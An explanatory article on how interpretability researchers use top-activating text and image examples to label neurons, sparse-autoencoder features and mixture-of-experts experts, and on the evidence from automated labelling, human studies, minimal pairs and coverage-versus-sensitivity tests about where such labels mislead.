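# Top-activating token examples as evidence of what a neural network component responds to

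## Components, activations and the highlighted display

A top-activating example is a snippet of text on which a component, one small part of a neural network, responds about as strongly as it ever does. Researchers who want to know what a component does in a language model often begin by collecting a dozen or more of these snippets. They colour the words where the response is strong and look for what those words share. If the words are all names of months, they label the component "names of months".

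The practice belongs to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks. It takes little effort, requires no theory of what the network should contain, and shows the reader real text. It also involves a large inference, because a component may be active on thousands of words in a modest collection of text, but its label usually rests on the twenty or so where it was most active.

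### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Language models work on tokens, which are words, punctuation marks or pieces of words. For example, a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). Because the display highlights tokens, a highlight may cover only part of a word.

The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind modern language models, a layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens. In Keller and Eisenmann's illustration, the vector for "bat" may start with traces of both the animal and the sport, then lose those of the animal if "baseball" came earlier in the text. The feed-forward part then works on each token's vector separately.

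Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it to what is already there, which Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, write as

r(next layer) = r(this layer) + Δr(attention) + Δr(feed-forward)

The running total r is the residual stream. After the last layer, the model multiplies it by a table of weights, the unembedding matrix, to get a score called a logit for every token in the vocabulary. A higher logit makes a token more likely to come next.

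The logit lens applies the model's final multiplication to the vector that a single component adds, to estimate which next tokens the component makes more likely. It works poorly in early layers, where the vectors are still far from the form the model uses to make its prediction.

### Neurons, features and experts

A neuron is one unit inside a feed-forward layer. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, sums the products and applies a simple function to the sum. Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, give the example of a neuron with weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01 and inputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The sum is 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666. Their function, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, so the result stays at 0.666. This result is the neuron's activation, which measures how strongly it responds. In a language model the inputs change from token to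 token, so a neuron has one activation for every token in the text.

Many neurons respond to several unrelated patterns, which makes them less suitable for labelling. A component that does this is called polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual suspected cause is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons.

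Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to recover those combinations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, which researchers train separately to describe the first network's internal state with a few active units. Bricken and colleagues write the description as

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here x is the model's internal state at one token, b is a constant vector, dᵢ is feature i's direction, and fᵢ(x) is its activation. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction of x and penalises the sum of the activations, which pushes most of them to zero at any token. The model they studied had 512 neurons in its feed-forward layer. Their main run described these with 4,096 features, and their largest runs used 131,072. The activation fᵢ(x) is a weighted sum followed by ReLU, as in Feucht and Bau's neuron, so the same kind of display works for both.

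The third kind of component is much bigger. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single feed-forward part of a layer with several parallel sub-networks, the experts, and uses only a few of them for any one token. A small network called the router scores all the experts for the token and selects the highest-scoring few. With x now standing for the token's vector as it enters the layer, the output is

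y = Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(x), summed over the selected experts

where Eᵢ(x) is the vector that expert i computes and gᵢ is the weight that the router gives it. If the router selects experts 3 and 7 with weights 0.7 and 0.3, the layer adds 0.7 E₃(x) + 0.3 E₇(x) to the residual stream, and the other experts do nothing for that token. OLMoE-1B-7B, one of the models in Herbst and colleagues' study, has 64 experts in each layer and selects 8 per token. Qwen3-30B-A3B selects 8 from 128. A token for which the router selected a particular expert is one of that expert's routed tokens.

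An expert has no single activation number, unlike a neuron or a feature. An active neuron always adds the same vector to the network's state, its output weights, scaled by its activation. A feature likewise stands for one fixed direction dᵢ, scaled by fᵢ. Once the direction is known, one number fully describes the component's contribution at that token. An expert in OLMoE-1B-7B contains 1,024 neurons of its own, and the vector it returns can point in a different direction at every token, so any single number for it loses information.

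Herbst and colleagues reject two possible measures of how strongly an expert responds to a token. The router's weight shows only that the expert had the opportunity to process the token, since the expert might still return a vector close to zero. The summed activations of the expert's internal neurons do not reflect its final output vector. They instead rank an expert's routed tokens by an impact score, which is the router's weight times the length of the expert's output vector. *RouterInterp* (2026) uses sparse-autoencoder features instead. Its method finds the features that best predict when the router selects an expert, collects texts where feature and expert are active together, and highlights the tokens on which the feature is active. Such a display is ordered by the strength of the feature's activation, not the expert's.

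### Making a display

Every display starts with a search corpus, the text searched for examples. The researcher runs the model over all of it and records the component's activation at every token. Corpus sizes vary widely. An early display in *(tentatively) Found 600+ Monosemantic Features in a Small LM Using Sparse Autoencoders* used 500,000 tokens. Herbst and colleagues took one random sequence of 32 tokens from each document until they had two million. Bricken and colleagues used 100 million tokens but kept only ten from any one context, which spreads the examples over many documents.

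Researchers then usually rank the snippets by their single highest activation, so a snippet with one token at 8.0 ranks above a snippet with ten tokens at 7.9, and keep the top of the list. Herbst and colleagues kept 40 snippets per expert and showed a random half of them to the explainer, the language model that writes the label. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, kept up to 12 per feature after deleting duplicates. Deleting duplicates is sensible with web text because one licence notice copied across a thousand pages could otherwise fill the display.

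Ranked snippets are often too long to read comfortably, so most displays show only a window of text around the peak token. Bricken and colleagues show four tokens on each side of it, and Meng and colleagues show up to 18. In a model that reads from left to right, only the peak token and the text before it can have caused the activation. Text after the peak only helps the reader follow the sentence. A narrow window may cut off the earlier word that activated the component.

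The last step is to mark the tokens. Bricken and colleagues shade active tokens orange. Other displays highlight only tokens whose activation or impact score passed a cut-off. Meng and colleagues put one kind of bracket around the peak token and another around every stretch of text that reaches at least 60 per cent of the snippet's own maximum. In Herbst and colleagues' figures, the highlighted words are routed tokens "which also received a high score".

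The choice of cut-off can change what a reader sees. Take an invented snippet, "The trial opens on 14 March 2019 in Lyon.", and an invented feature with these activations:

| Token | Activation | Cut-off at 60% of the peak (4.8) | Cut-off at 20% of the peak (1.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.0 | | |
| trial | 0.3 | | |
| opens | 0.9 | | |
| on | 2.6 | | highlighted |
| 14 | 5.2 | highlighted | highlighted |
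| March | 8.0 | highlighted | highlighted |
| 2019 | 4.4 | | highlighted |
| in | 0.7 | | |
| Lyon | 1.9 | | highlighted |
| . | 0.0 | | |

With the higher cut-off, the reader sees "14 March" and will probably think of calendar dates. With the lower one, the reader sees "on 14 March 2019" and "Lyon", and might well write "when and where an event takes place", even though the feature and the text are the same. With either cut-off, the reader can't see that the feature was also faintly active on "trial", "opens" and "in".

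When the cut-off depends on each snippet's own maximum, highlights show which tokens stand out within a snippet, but readers cannot use them to compare one snippet with another. The 60 per cent rule leaves "2019" unhighlighted at 4.4 in the first snippet, but would highlight a token at 1.2 in a second snippet whose peak was only 2.0.

A finished page usually also includes some statistics. Neuronpedia, a public website with a page for each component it covers, has one for a feature in an early layer of Google's model Gemma-2-9B. The language model GPT-4o-mini labelled this feature "instances of the word 'top' in various forms and capitalizations". The tokens whose logits the feature raises most are also forms of "top", including "TOP", "tops" and the Japanese トップ. The search corpus consisted of 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each, or about 3.1 million tokens, and the feature is active on 0.131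 per cent of tokens. At that rate, it is active on roughly 4,100 tokens in the corpus, and a display of twenty snippets shows twenty of these as peaks.

The label is meant to describe all 4,100 active tokens, and it can be wrong in two ways. Suppose that 3,700 of these tokens are forms of "top", and that the corpus contains 5,000 forms of "top" altogether. The label's coverage, the share of the component's active tokens that the label fits, is then about 90 per cent. The sensitivity, the share of tokens fitting the label on which the component is active, is 74 per cent. If one treats the label as a prediction of when the component is active, coverage is its recall and sensitivity is its precision. Twenty top-ranked snippets are not enough to calculate either figure, so many projects have a second language model, the scorer, test the label on other examples.

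### From preferred stimuli to feature browsers

Long before language models existed, neuroscientists characterised cells by their preferred stimulus, the sight or sound that makes a cell fire most. In a famous 2005 case, Quiroga and colleagues reported a neuron in a human hippocampus that fired for pictures of the actress Halle Berry dressed as Catwoman, for drawings of her and for her written name, but not for other well-known actors. Feucht and Bau, who recount the case, add that Gabriel Kreiman, who co-wrote the 2005 paper, now doubts this line of work.

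Dumitru Erhan applied the idea to artificial networks in 2009. Instead of searching a collection of images, his method started from an arbitrary image and adjusted it step by step, holding its overall magnitude fixed, until the chosen neuron's activation was as high as possible. In a network for handwritten digits, neurons in early layers responded most strongly to lines and curves in particular places, and neurons in late layers to whole digits. Chris Olah and others refined the technique, and the OpenAI Microscope website displayed the resulting images for every unit of several vision networks.

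Other researchers, including Bau, returned to real images. For each unit of a vision network, they marked the image regions where its activation was in its top 1 per cent. They then measured how much those regions overlapped with areas that a separate model had labelled as, for example, aeroplane, head or fur. A region marked for exceeding a cut-off closely resembles a highlighted token in text. Goh and colleagues later combined synthetic pictures with real examples to argue that CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, contains a neuron for Spider-Man.

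For text, researchers turned to searching for real examples, because tokens are discrete and a word can't be changed slightly to raise an activation. Vijayakumar (2022) surveys early work of this kind in *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers*. One group treated the units of a feed-forward layer as pattern detectors, retrieved the inputs that activated each unit most, and asked people to name the patterns they saw.

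Labelling neurons by hand is slow, though, and a large model has a great many of them. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used the language model GPT-4 to label them instead, and OpenAI publicly released labels and viewing tools for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2. According to EleutherAI, a research group that works on the same problem, the prompt listed the tokens one to a line, each followed by its activation, rather than showing them as coloured text.

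Neuronpedia grew out of that release. In *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, Lin (2025) says he started it in the summer of 2023 by combining OpenAI's data with Neuroscope, Neel Nanda's collection for the same purpose, to make a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 Small. For a while it was also a game in which visitors wrote more than 10,000 labels, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. The site now offers over five terabytes of data and a search across 50 million features and other directions. Its pages include top activations, top logits and activation density. It also hosts sparse-autoencoder features for gpt-oss-20b, a mixture-of-experts model.

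Recent displays often include examples that activate the component less strongly, as well as the top ones. For each neuron, *Sparse Transformer* (2026) shows contexts at several activation levels and the tokens that the neuron's output weights promote or suppress. Its 20 neurons are a random sample, four from each layer. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the features in their detailed case studies because they were easy to analyse. A random sample of 20 is small, but it is better evidence about the typical component than a hand-picked sample of any size.

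## How shared examples become a label

If the name of a month is highlighted in all twenty snippets in a feature's display, then twenty of the feature's strongest activations in one search corpus fell on month names. Readers will take the label "names of months" to cover every token on which the feature is active, in any text the model processes. Inferring that label from the snippets requires six assumptions, which researchers seldom write down.

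### The premises

1. The ranking measures the response. For a neuron or a feature this is almost true by definition, since the activation is the response. For an expert it depends on which score the researcher picks, and a ranking by router weight alone could put tokens at the top for which the expert does almost nothing.

2. The top represents the rest. This fails if the weaker activations fall on something else. The feature might reach its highest values on "March" and "October" but be active far more often, at lower values, on "Tuesday", "noon" and "last week". "Expressions of time" would then be a better label.

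3. The search corpus represents the inputs of interest. A corpus of English news contains hardly any computer code, so a display made from it can't reveal that the feature is also active on variable names. For a neuron in the language model BERT, researchers found one pattern in the top examples from one collection of text and a different pattern in those from another.

4. The shared pattern drives the activation and does not merely accompany it. In news text, month names often occur inside dates. The feature may respond to dates and stay at zero for "March is usually wet here".

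5. There is one pattern. A polysemantic neuron may respond to month names and also to chess openings. If the month names produce slightly higher activations, they will fill the whole display. An expert, with a thousand or so neurons of its own, has room for many patterns, and a single label may fit few of its tokens.

6. The response tells us the component's role. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It could be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter, or it could be keeping count of sentences. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, draw the same line between a concept that a model encodes and one that it uses.

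Most of these failures can't be seen in the display. The same twenty snippets could appear whether the feature responds to months, dates or expressions of time, and whether or not the model uses the information. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argue that attractive displays make the problem worse, because a vivid picture makes people feel they understand whether or not the picture is accurate.

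The number of premises a researcher needs depends on the claim. Reporting only that the highest activations in this corpus fell on month names requires just the first premise. A researcher who switches the feature off and expects the model to stop mentioning months but otherwise behave the same needs all six.

### One model writes the label, another tests it

In 2023 OpenAI automated the whole inference from examples to labels for GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters and 307,200 feed-forward neurons spread evenly over 48 layers. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure. OpenAI's researchers ran 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens each, about 3.8 million tokens, through the model and recorded every neuron's activation at every token. For each neuron, they gave the five excerpts with the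 highest single activations to GPT-4, the explainer, which wrote a short label.

GPT-4 also acted as the scorer, which OpenAI called the simulator. It received the label and excerpts that the explainer had not seen, and predicted the neuron's activation at each token. Given the label "names of months" and the text "We met in April near Lyon", it should predict a high value at "April" and roughly zero elsewhere. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, which is an imperfect measure.

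Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, report that the OpenAI team got better labels when it showed the explainer highly activating excerpts rather than random ones. The team also used both top and random excerpts for scoring, because neurons are active so rarely that a purely random sample may contain almost no activity to predict.

The scores were mostly low. OpenAI reported over 1,000 neurons whose labels scored at least 0.8, and Huang and colleagues put the number at about 1,700, or 0.6 per cent of all neurons. When Lee and colleagues reran the method on randomly chosen neurons, with GPT-4 as the explainer and a smaller model as the simulator, the average score was 0.12. Labels got worse in later layers and for larger models. OpenAI said that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting, and that GPT-4 failed to understand many of the interesting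 ones.

Low scores could mean that GPT-4 is bad at spotting patterns or that the neurons have no single pattern to spot, and there is evidence for both. Human-written labels were better than GPT-4's, so GPT-4's labelling explains some of the low scores. But the team also searched for combinations of neurons that would be easy to label, alternately writing a label for a combination and adjusting the combination to fit it. According to Atkinson and Feucht, the combinations in one layer averaged 0.718 and single neurons averaged 0.147. The comparison is biased towards the combinations because the procedure optimised them for the score itself. Still, it shows that GPT-4 could write high-scoring labels when it had something simple to describe.

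Lee and colleagues also tested how much information the explainer needs. The original prompt listed every token with its activation and averaged 2,338 tokens. They replaced it with a 959-token prompt that gave the plain text followed by a list of the most active tokens. Five authors rated the labels from 1 to 5 without knowing which prompt had produced them. With the weaker GPT-3.5 as explainer, the short prompt raised the average rating from 3.49 to 4.31. With GPT-4, the ratings were 4.40 and 4.37, too close to tell apart. GPT-4 apparently didn't need the exact activation values or the weaker activations in those excerpts.

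These results are now mainly of historical interest because researchers have largely moved from neurons to sparse-autoencoder features. The pipeline in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) labels each feature of a sparse autoencoder and has been used on several models. EleutherAI estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features this way would cost $1,300 with the open model Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 with earlier methods.

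Some newer pipelines no longer rely only on the top-activating examples. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) sorts a feature's activations into 20 bins by strength and draws 100 examples from across the range, with extra weight on the rare strong ones. Newer pipelines still generate labels from examples, and Neuronpedia still offers OpenAI's prompt format with newer explainers. For one neuron in GPT-2 Small, the site shows two labels made with that format. GPT-4 Turbo wrote "words that indicate personal names or locations". GPT-5 described mentions of a particular basketball player and, separately, repeated numerals and patterns like ASCII art. The page gives no score for either label, so a visitor cannot tell which to believe, though GPT-5's label suggests that the neuron responds to more than one pattern.

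### Can people predict a response from top examples?

The best evidence for the practice comes from vision networks. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people who have seen the images that most activate a unit can predict its response to new ones. The experiments used Inception V1, a convolutional neural network (CNN) that classifies photographs. Each unit was one of the network's channels, and its activation was averaged over the whole image.

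In each trial, the participant saw nine images that activated a unit very strongly and nine that activated it very weakly. Between them were two new photographs, one from each extreme, and the participant had to pick the one that activated the unit strongly. With real photographs as examples, ten participants were right 92 per cent of the time. With synthetic images optimised to activate the unit, they were right 82 per cent of the time. Without any examples, they were close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

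That is a strong result for such a simple method, and it does not seem to depend on choosing easy units, since participants did not do significantly better on units that looked especially interpretable than on random ones. In a second experiment, with 23 participants, laypeople did as well as people who knew the field. Accuracy did depend on the number of examples, rising from 73 per cent with a single top photograph to 91 per cent with nine strong and nine weak ones. Some participants said that the weak examples had been important to their decisions. A page of top-activating text usually has no equivalent to these, apart from the unhighlighted words around each peak.

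Borowski and colleagues made the task as easy as they could by taking both new photographs from the extremes. In 2023, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested harder versions of the task in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. They first repeated the easy version with nine networks and 767 units, and collected over 130,000 responses. Accuracy with real photographs was about 80 per cent, and newer, larger networks were no easier to predict than Inception V1.

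For two of the networks, the researchers then kept the same example images but tested participants on photographs that activated the unit less strongly, from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of its activations. Accuracy dropped sharply even at the 99th percentile, where a photograph still activates the unit more than 99% of the others do. The researchers checked whether the strongest activations formed a separate cluster with its own meaning, which would have made the test unfair, and found a single smooth distribution. So participants had learned to recognise the extreme end of a unit's range but knew much less about activations just below it, which is evidence against assuming that a unit's top examples represent the rest of its activations.

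*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people knew what in an image caused the activation, which neither of the earlier experiments had done. The researchers took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, one with a square patch where it reduced the activation most and the other with the patch where it reduced the activation least. Participants saw nine example images and had to say which copy activated the unit more. Anyone who knows that a unit responds to dogs' eyes should know that covering the eyes reduces the activation more than covering the tail.

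| Examples shown | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Top photographs | 67% |
| Synthetic images | 67% |
| Top photographs, blurred except for one important patch | 66% |

Each row comes from 50 online participants. Top photographs improved scores by only seven points. A simple rule that ignores the examples and chooses the copy in which the main object is less covered scored 63 per cent. Two of the researchers also took the test and scored 73 per cent with top photographs and 62 per cent without examples.

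The blurred photographs, which directed participants to the part of the image that mattered most, are the closest equivalent here to a highlighted token, and they gave no advantage over ordinary photographs. The gap between 92 and 67 per cent overstates the difference in what people had learned, because the task is harder than picking between two unrelated photographs and the two activations were close together in some trials. Even so, top examples were much more useful for predicting which images activate a unit strongly than for working out why.

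### Separating two properties that occur together

Properties often occur together, which makes it hard to tell which one a unit responds to. Dogs' eyes usually appear in dogs' faces, so a unit's top photographs will contain both, whichever one it responds to. *Feature Visualization* (Olah et al., 2017) gives other examples, with captions such as "Baseball—or stripes?" and "Clouds—or fluffiness?". It proposes synthetic images as a remedy, because they should contain only what causes the activation. The occlusion experiment gives little support for this remedy, at least for human viewers.

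A high score doesn't show that the label is correct either, because the simulator is tested on new excerpts from the same kind of text. Month names still tend to occur inside dates there, so "names of months" will predict a date feature's activations quite well. OpenAI acknowledges that its labels describe a correlation and that even high-scoring ones could do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text.

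The remedy for text is to write the missing cases. Take an invented feature with these top-activating examples, in which the sums of money are the highlighted tokens:

- "The jury awarded the widow £2 million"
- "a judge ordered the airline to refund £310,000"
- "the tribunal told the council to pay him £9,500"

Every highlight is both a sum of money and something a court has ordered. Minimal pairs, which are pairs of texts that differ in only one property, can separate the two. Changing each property separately, and then both together, gives four sentences including the original. The table shows the highest activation in each sentence for three invented features, any of which could have produced the display above.

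| Text | Court order | Sum of money | Feature A | Feature B | Feature C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The court told the firm to send its tenants £40,000. | yes | yes | 7.6 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| The board told the firm to send its tenants £40,000. | no | yes | 7.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| The court told the firm to send its tenants 40,000 leaflets. | yes | no | 0.4 | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| The board told the firm to send its tenants 40,000 leaflets. | no | no | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

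Feature A responds to sums of money, and the courts in its top examples are a coincidence of the corpus. Feature B responds to whatever a court orders. Feature C needs both properties, so its label should be something like "sums of money that a court orders someone to pay". A researcher who tested only the first two sentences would see the activation collapse for both B and C and could not tell them apart. Results for real features are often less clear. If removing a property lowered the activation from 7.6 to 4, that property would contribute without being essential, and the description should include the size of the drop.

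A pair of sentences tests only the properties that differ between them. The model processes text from left to right, so the word "leaflets" can't affect the activation at "40,000". The only difference at that point is the pound sign. Feature A may therefore respond to pound signs rather than to money in general, and another pair, with "€40,000" or "forty thousand pounds", would test this. "Court" and "board" also differ in more than their connection with the law. Repeating the test with "judge" and "manager", "tribunal" and "committee", and with quite different sentences would help, because a drop that appears in only one sentence is weak evidence.

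It also helps to write down the expected result first. Leavitt and Morcos warn that visual inspection can work like a Rorschach test, in which researchers find what they already believe. They recommend hypotheses that name a specific change and its predicted effect, together with a rival hypothesis that predicts something else. For example, "Replacing 'court' with 'board' will leave the activation above 6" is easier to refute than "This feature is about money", and here B and C would refute it.

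In a minimal-pair test on an expert, changing a word can reduce the expert's contribution in two ways. The router may no longer select the expert, so the expert doesn't process the token, or the router may still select it but the expert returns a shorter vector. Only the second case is evidence about the expert's own computation, so the test should record whether the router selected the expert as well as the impact score.

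The hardest part is often deciding which properties to vary. Golimblevskaia and colleagues point out that activations alone do not always show which input tokens caused them, and that an explainer given only highlighted text may produce a description as vague as "variety of words on variety of topics". One of their features activates on references to things the text has already mentioned. The highlighted words may have nothing in common, because the cause is the earlier mention. Their method traces how much each earlier token contributed through the model's attention components and hides those that contributed little, which leaves a good list of things to vary.

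Language models can help test and revise labels. OpenAI raised its scores by asking GPT-4 to think of possible counterexamples to a label and then revise the label based on the neuron's activations. Atkinson and Feucht describe MAIA, an automated agent for studying vision networks. It proposes a hypothesis about a unit, generates or edits images to test it, examines the activations and plans the next experiment.

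### A test on "reasoning" features

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest application to language-model features here. Several earlier projects had looked for features that are much more active on text in which a model reasons step by step than on other text, and took them to represent reasoning. But step-by-step text is also full of words such as "wait", "but" and "let", so reasoning and its vocabulary are correlated, as courts and money are.

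For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, the researchers selected the 100 features with the largest difference. They found the words and short phrases on which each feature was most active and inserted a few of them into text that contained no reasoning, for example by putting three words at the start or scattering them through the text. The altered text differed from the original in vocabulary but not in reasoning. Depending on the combination, between 45 and 90 per cent of the features became active.

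For the remaining features, a language model wrote two more kinds of text. The first imitated the wording or structure that seemed to activate each feature but contained no reasoning, and it activated the features. The second paraphrased each feature's top-activating examples, keeping the reasoning but changing the words, and it suppressed activation. No feature in any of the 22 combinations met all the researchers' criteria for representing reasoning.

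Ma and colleagues also offer a reason why sparse autoencoders may be especially prone to picking up such cues. They write the model's internal state on a piece of reasoning as

h = a v₁ + b g

where v₁ is the direction of a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", and g is random variation spread evenly over many other directions. The variation stands for all the different ways of wording the same reasoning. In their simplified model, a sparsity penalty of strength λ reduces the size of every coordinate by λ/2 and turns any smaller coordinate into zero.

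Suppose a and b are both 1, λ is 0.4, and the variation is spread over 400 directions. The cue lies in a single direction, so it shrinks only from 1 to 0.8. The variation is just as large in total, but its typical size in each direction is 1/√400 = 0.05, well below the cut-off of 0.2. The researchers prove a bound that implies less than 0.01 per cent of the variation's squared length survives on average. The autoencoder therefore keeps "wait" and discards nearly everything else about the reasoning. Real training is more complicated, and the researchers present the model as a motivation for their experiments, not as proof that the same thing happens in practice.

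The insertion test measures the rise in activation relative to how much activations vary within the original and altered texts. If a feature is almost always near zero on ordinary text, a small rise can therefore count as a large effect, even though the feature is far more active on real reasoning. Inserting "wait" may also show only that the word is enough to produce some activation, and the feature might respond to the surrounding reasoning too. The paraphrases test this better because they keep the reasoning and change only the wording. If rewording suppresses the activation, the reasoning alone was not enough to produce it.

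## Weaker activations and missed instances

Ma and colleagues' paraphrases fit the label "reasoning" but did not activate the features. Top-activating examples can't reveal such misses because every snippet shown contains a high activation. They also omit nearly all of the component's weaker activations.

The top-activating examples can all fit a component's label even when most of its activations don't and the component misses many instances of the pattern. In an invented example, a researcher runs 1,000,000 tokens through a model. The component is active on 10,000 of them, and the pattern named in its label occurs on 2,000. Only 1,500 tokens are in both groups, so the component is active on 8,500 tokens without the pattern and inactive on 500 tokens with it.

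| | Pattern present | Pattern absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component active | 1,500 | 8,500 | 10,000 |
| Component inactive | 500 | 989,500 | 990,000 |
| Total | 2,000 | 998,000 | 1,000,000 |

Coverage is 1,500 out of 10,000, or 15 per cent. Sensitivity is 1,500 out of 2,000, or 75 per cent. Despite the low coverage, all of the top twenty examples may fit the label, because they make up only 0.2 per cent of the active tokens. That will happen whenever the pattern produces the strongest activations, for example if the 10,000 active tokens look like this:

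| Activation | Active tokens | Tokens that fit the label | Share that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 10 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| 6 to 8 | 300 | 290 | 97% |
| 4 to 6 | 600 | 480 | 80% |
| 2 to 4 | 1,500 | 330 | 22% |
| 0 to 2 | 7,500 | 300 | 4% |

A random sample of twenty active tokens would show the low coverage, since only about three would fit the label. That sample can't include the 500 occurrences of the pattern that the component misses, so the researcher also needs to sample from all occurrences of the pattern. The component would be inactive on about five out of twenty of these.

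Coverage and sensitivity are each easy to raise at the expense of the other. The label "any token" has perfect coverage here, but its sensitivity is 1 per cent. The usual human check, in which people judge whether a label fits the most active inputs, would not reveal the low sensitivity. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) points out that this check measures only coverage, and only for the most active inputs. The paper also reports two sanity checks of common scoring measures, in which many of the measures gave the same score after massive changes to the record of where the concept occurs.

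### Where a label stops fitting

Bricken and colleagues wanted to avoid relying on top examples because many polysemantic neurons seem to respond to a single pattern until one looks at their weaker activations. They divided each component's range, from zero to its maximum, into 11 equal intervals and sampled evenly from them. Adam Jermyn, one of the authors, then scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons in a blinded test. He gave each interval up to 14 points, based on how confident he was in an interpretation, how specific it was, and how well it fitted the highlighted tokens and the next tokens the component made more likely.

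The median feature interval scored 12. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form a hypothesis about it. Feature intervals with stronger activations fit the overall interpretation better than those with weaker ones.

A median of 12 is impressive, but it is probably too high as a measure of coverage, because sampling evenly by strength gives weak activations much less weight than their share of active tokens would. In the invented example, the lowest fifth of the activation range contains three quarters of the active tokens but would supply only a fifth of the sample.

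For a few features, Bricken and colleagues could count the tokens that fit the label instead of judging examples by eye. One feature responds to Arabic script, which a program can recognise from the characters. Arabic script makes up only 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the feature is active. The share rises from 25 per cent where the feature is barely active to 98 per cent where its activation is above 5. The weakest activations are far from random, since 25 per cent is almost 200 times the share of Arabic overall, but the label "Arabic script" doesn't describe the other three quarters of them.

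Low coverage can also result from a flawed test. Another feature responds to DNA sequences, and the researchers tested for strings made only of the letters A, T, C and G. Many of the feature's weaker activations failed this test. But when the researchers examined random examples, nearly all the disagreements were on real DNA sequences that the test had missed, such as "TGG AGT", which contains a space.

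Bricken and colleagues suggest that one reason a good feature might respond weakly to the wrong things is that the direction the autoencoder learned may be at a slight angle to the correct one. Suppose the angle is 10 degrees, and the learned direction leans towards an unrelated pattern. When that pattern appears with strength 5, the feature activates at about 5 × sin 10° ≈ 0.9. The top examples would show only the intended pattern, because a strength of 5 in the correct direction gives an activation of about 4.9.

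### Several labels for one neuron

Weaker activations can also come from a second pattern that deserves its own label. Imagine a neuron in a vision network with an activation of about 3 for dogs and about 2 for cats. Its top images will all show dogs, and "dogs" will miss every cat. Researchers have tried several ways to write a fuller description, which Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, compare:

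- Compositional explanations join concepts with logical operators, as in "cat OR dog", but explain only the highest activations.
- Clustered compositional explanations divide the neuron's range into five bands and write a separate logical formula for each.
- Linear explanations add concepts together with weights, as in "3 × dog + 2 × cat".

The linear version also predicts how strong each response will be. For the imaginary neuron, it predicts 3 for a dog, 2 for a cat and 5 for a picture of both. The last prediction could be wrong, but someone can check it.

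To score these methods automatically, Oikarinen and colleagues used SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, to estimate where each concept occurs. They then measured how well each explanation's predictions correlated with the neuron's activations. On a late layer of ResNet-50, an image classifier, the average correlation was 0.140 for compositional explanations with three concepts and 0.151 for clustered ones with fifteen. Linear explanations built from the dataset's own category names averaged 0.179 with one concept and 0.292 with several.

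Labelling each band separately therefore made surprisingly little difference. The limited vocabulary may explain this better than the bands do. Both compositional methods took their concepts from Broden, a collection of annotated images that lacks many of the animal species this layer responds to, so some bands may have had no good label available.

Another approach is to group the top examples and label each group. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, crop a neuron's 20 most activating images to the region with the highest activation, then group similar crops before labeling them. This works well if several patterns produce similarly high activations. It would not help with the dog and cat neuron if the search corpus contained 20 good pictures of dogs, because no cat would reach the top 20.

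### Testing labels on all inputs

The most thorough test of a label would check it against every input in the search corpus. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* proposed a way to estimate the result from a small sample, and the final version of the study, *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), applied it to 200 vision neurons. The measure is the correlation between the neuron's activations and the presence of the concept:

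ρ = (1/N) Σ (aᵢ − μₐ)(cᵢ − μ꜀) / (σₐσ꜀)

Here aᵢ is the neuron's activation on image i, and cᵢ is 1 if the concept is present and 0 otherwise. The μs and σs are their means and standard deviations, and N is the number of images. The correlation is lower when the neuron is active on images without the concept or inactive on images with it. In the invented case, the correlation is 0.33 if one records only whether the component is active. "Any token" wouldn't get a score, because its c never varies.

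Computing the neuron's activations takes very little time, but people have to identify which images contain the concept. The study used the 50,000 images in the validation set of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Having three people check all of them for one label would cost about $600. Checking only a small random sample doesn't help much, because most concepts are rare. If a concept appears in 50 of the 50,000 images, a random sample of 180 will usually contain none of them.

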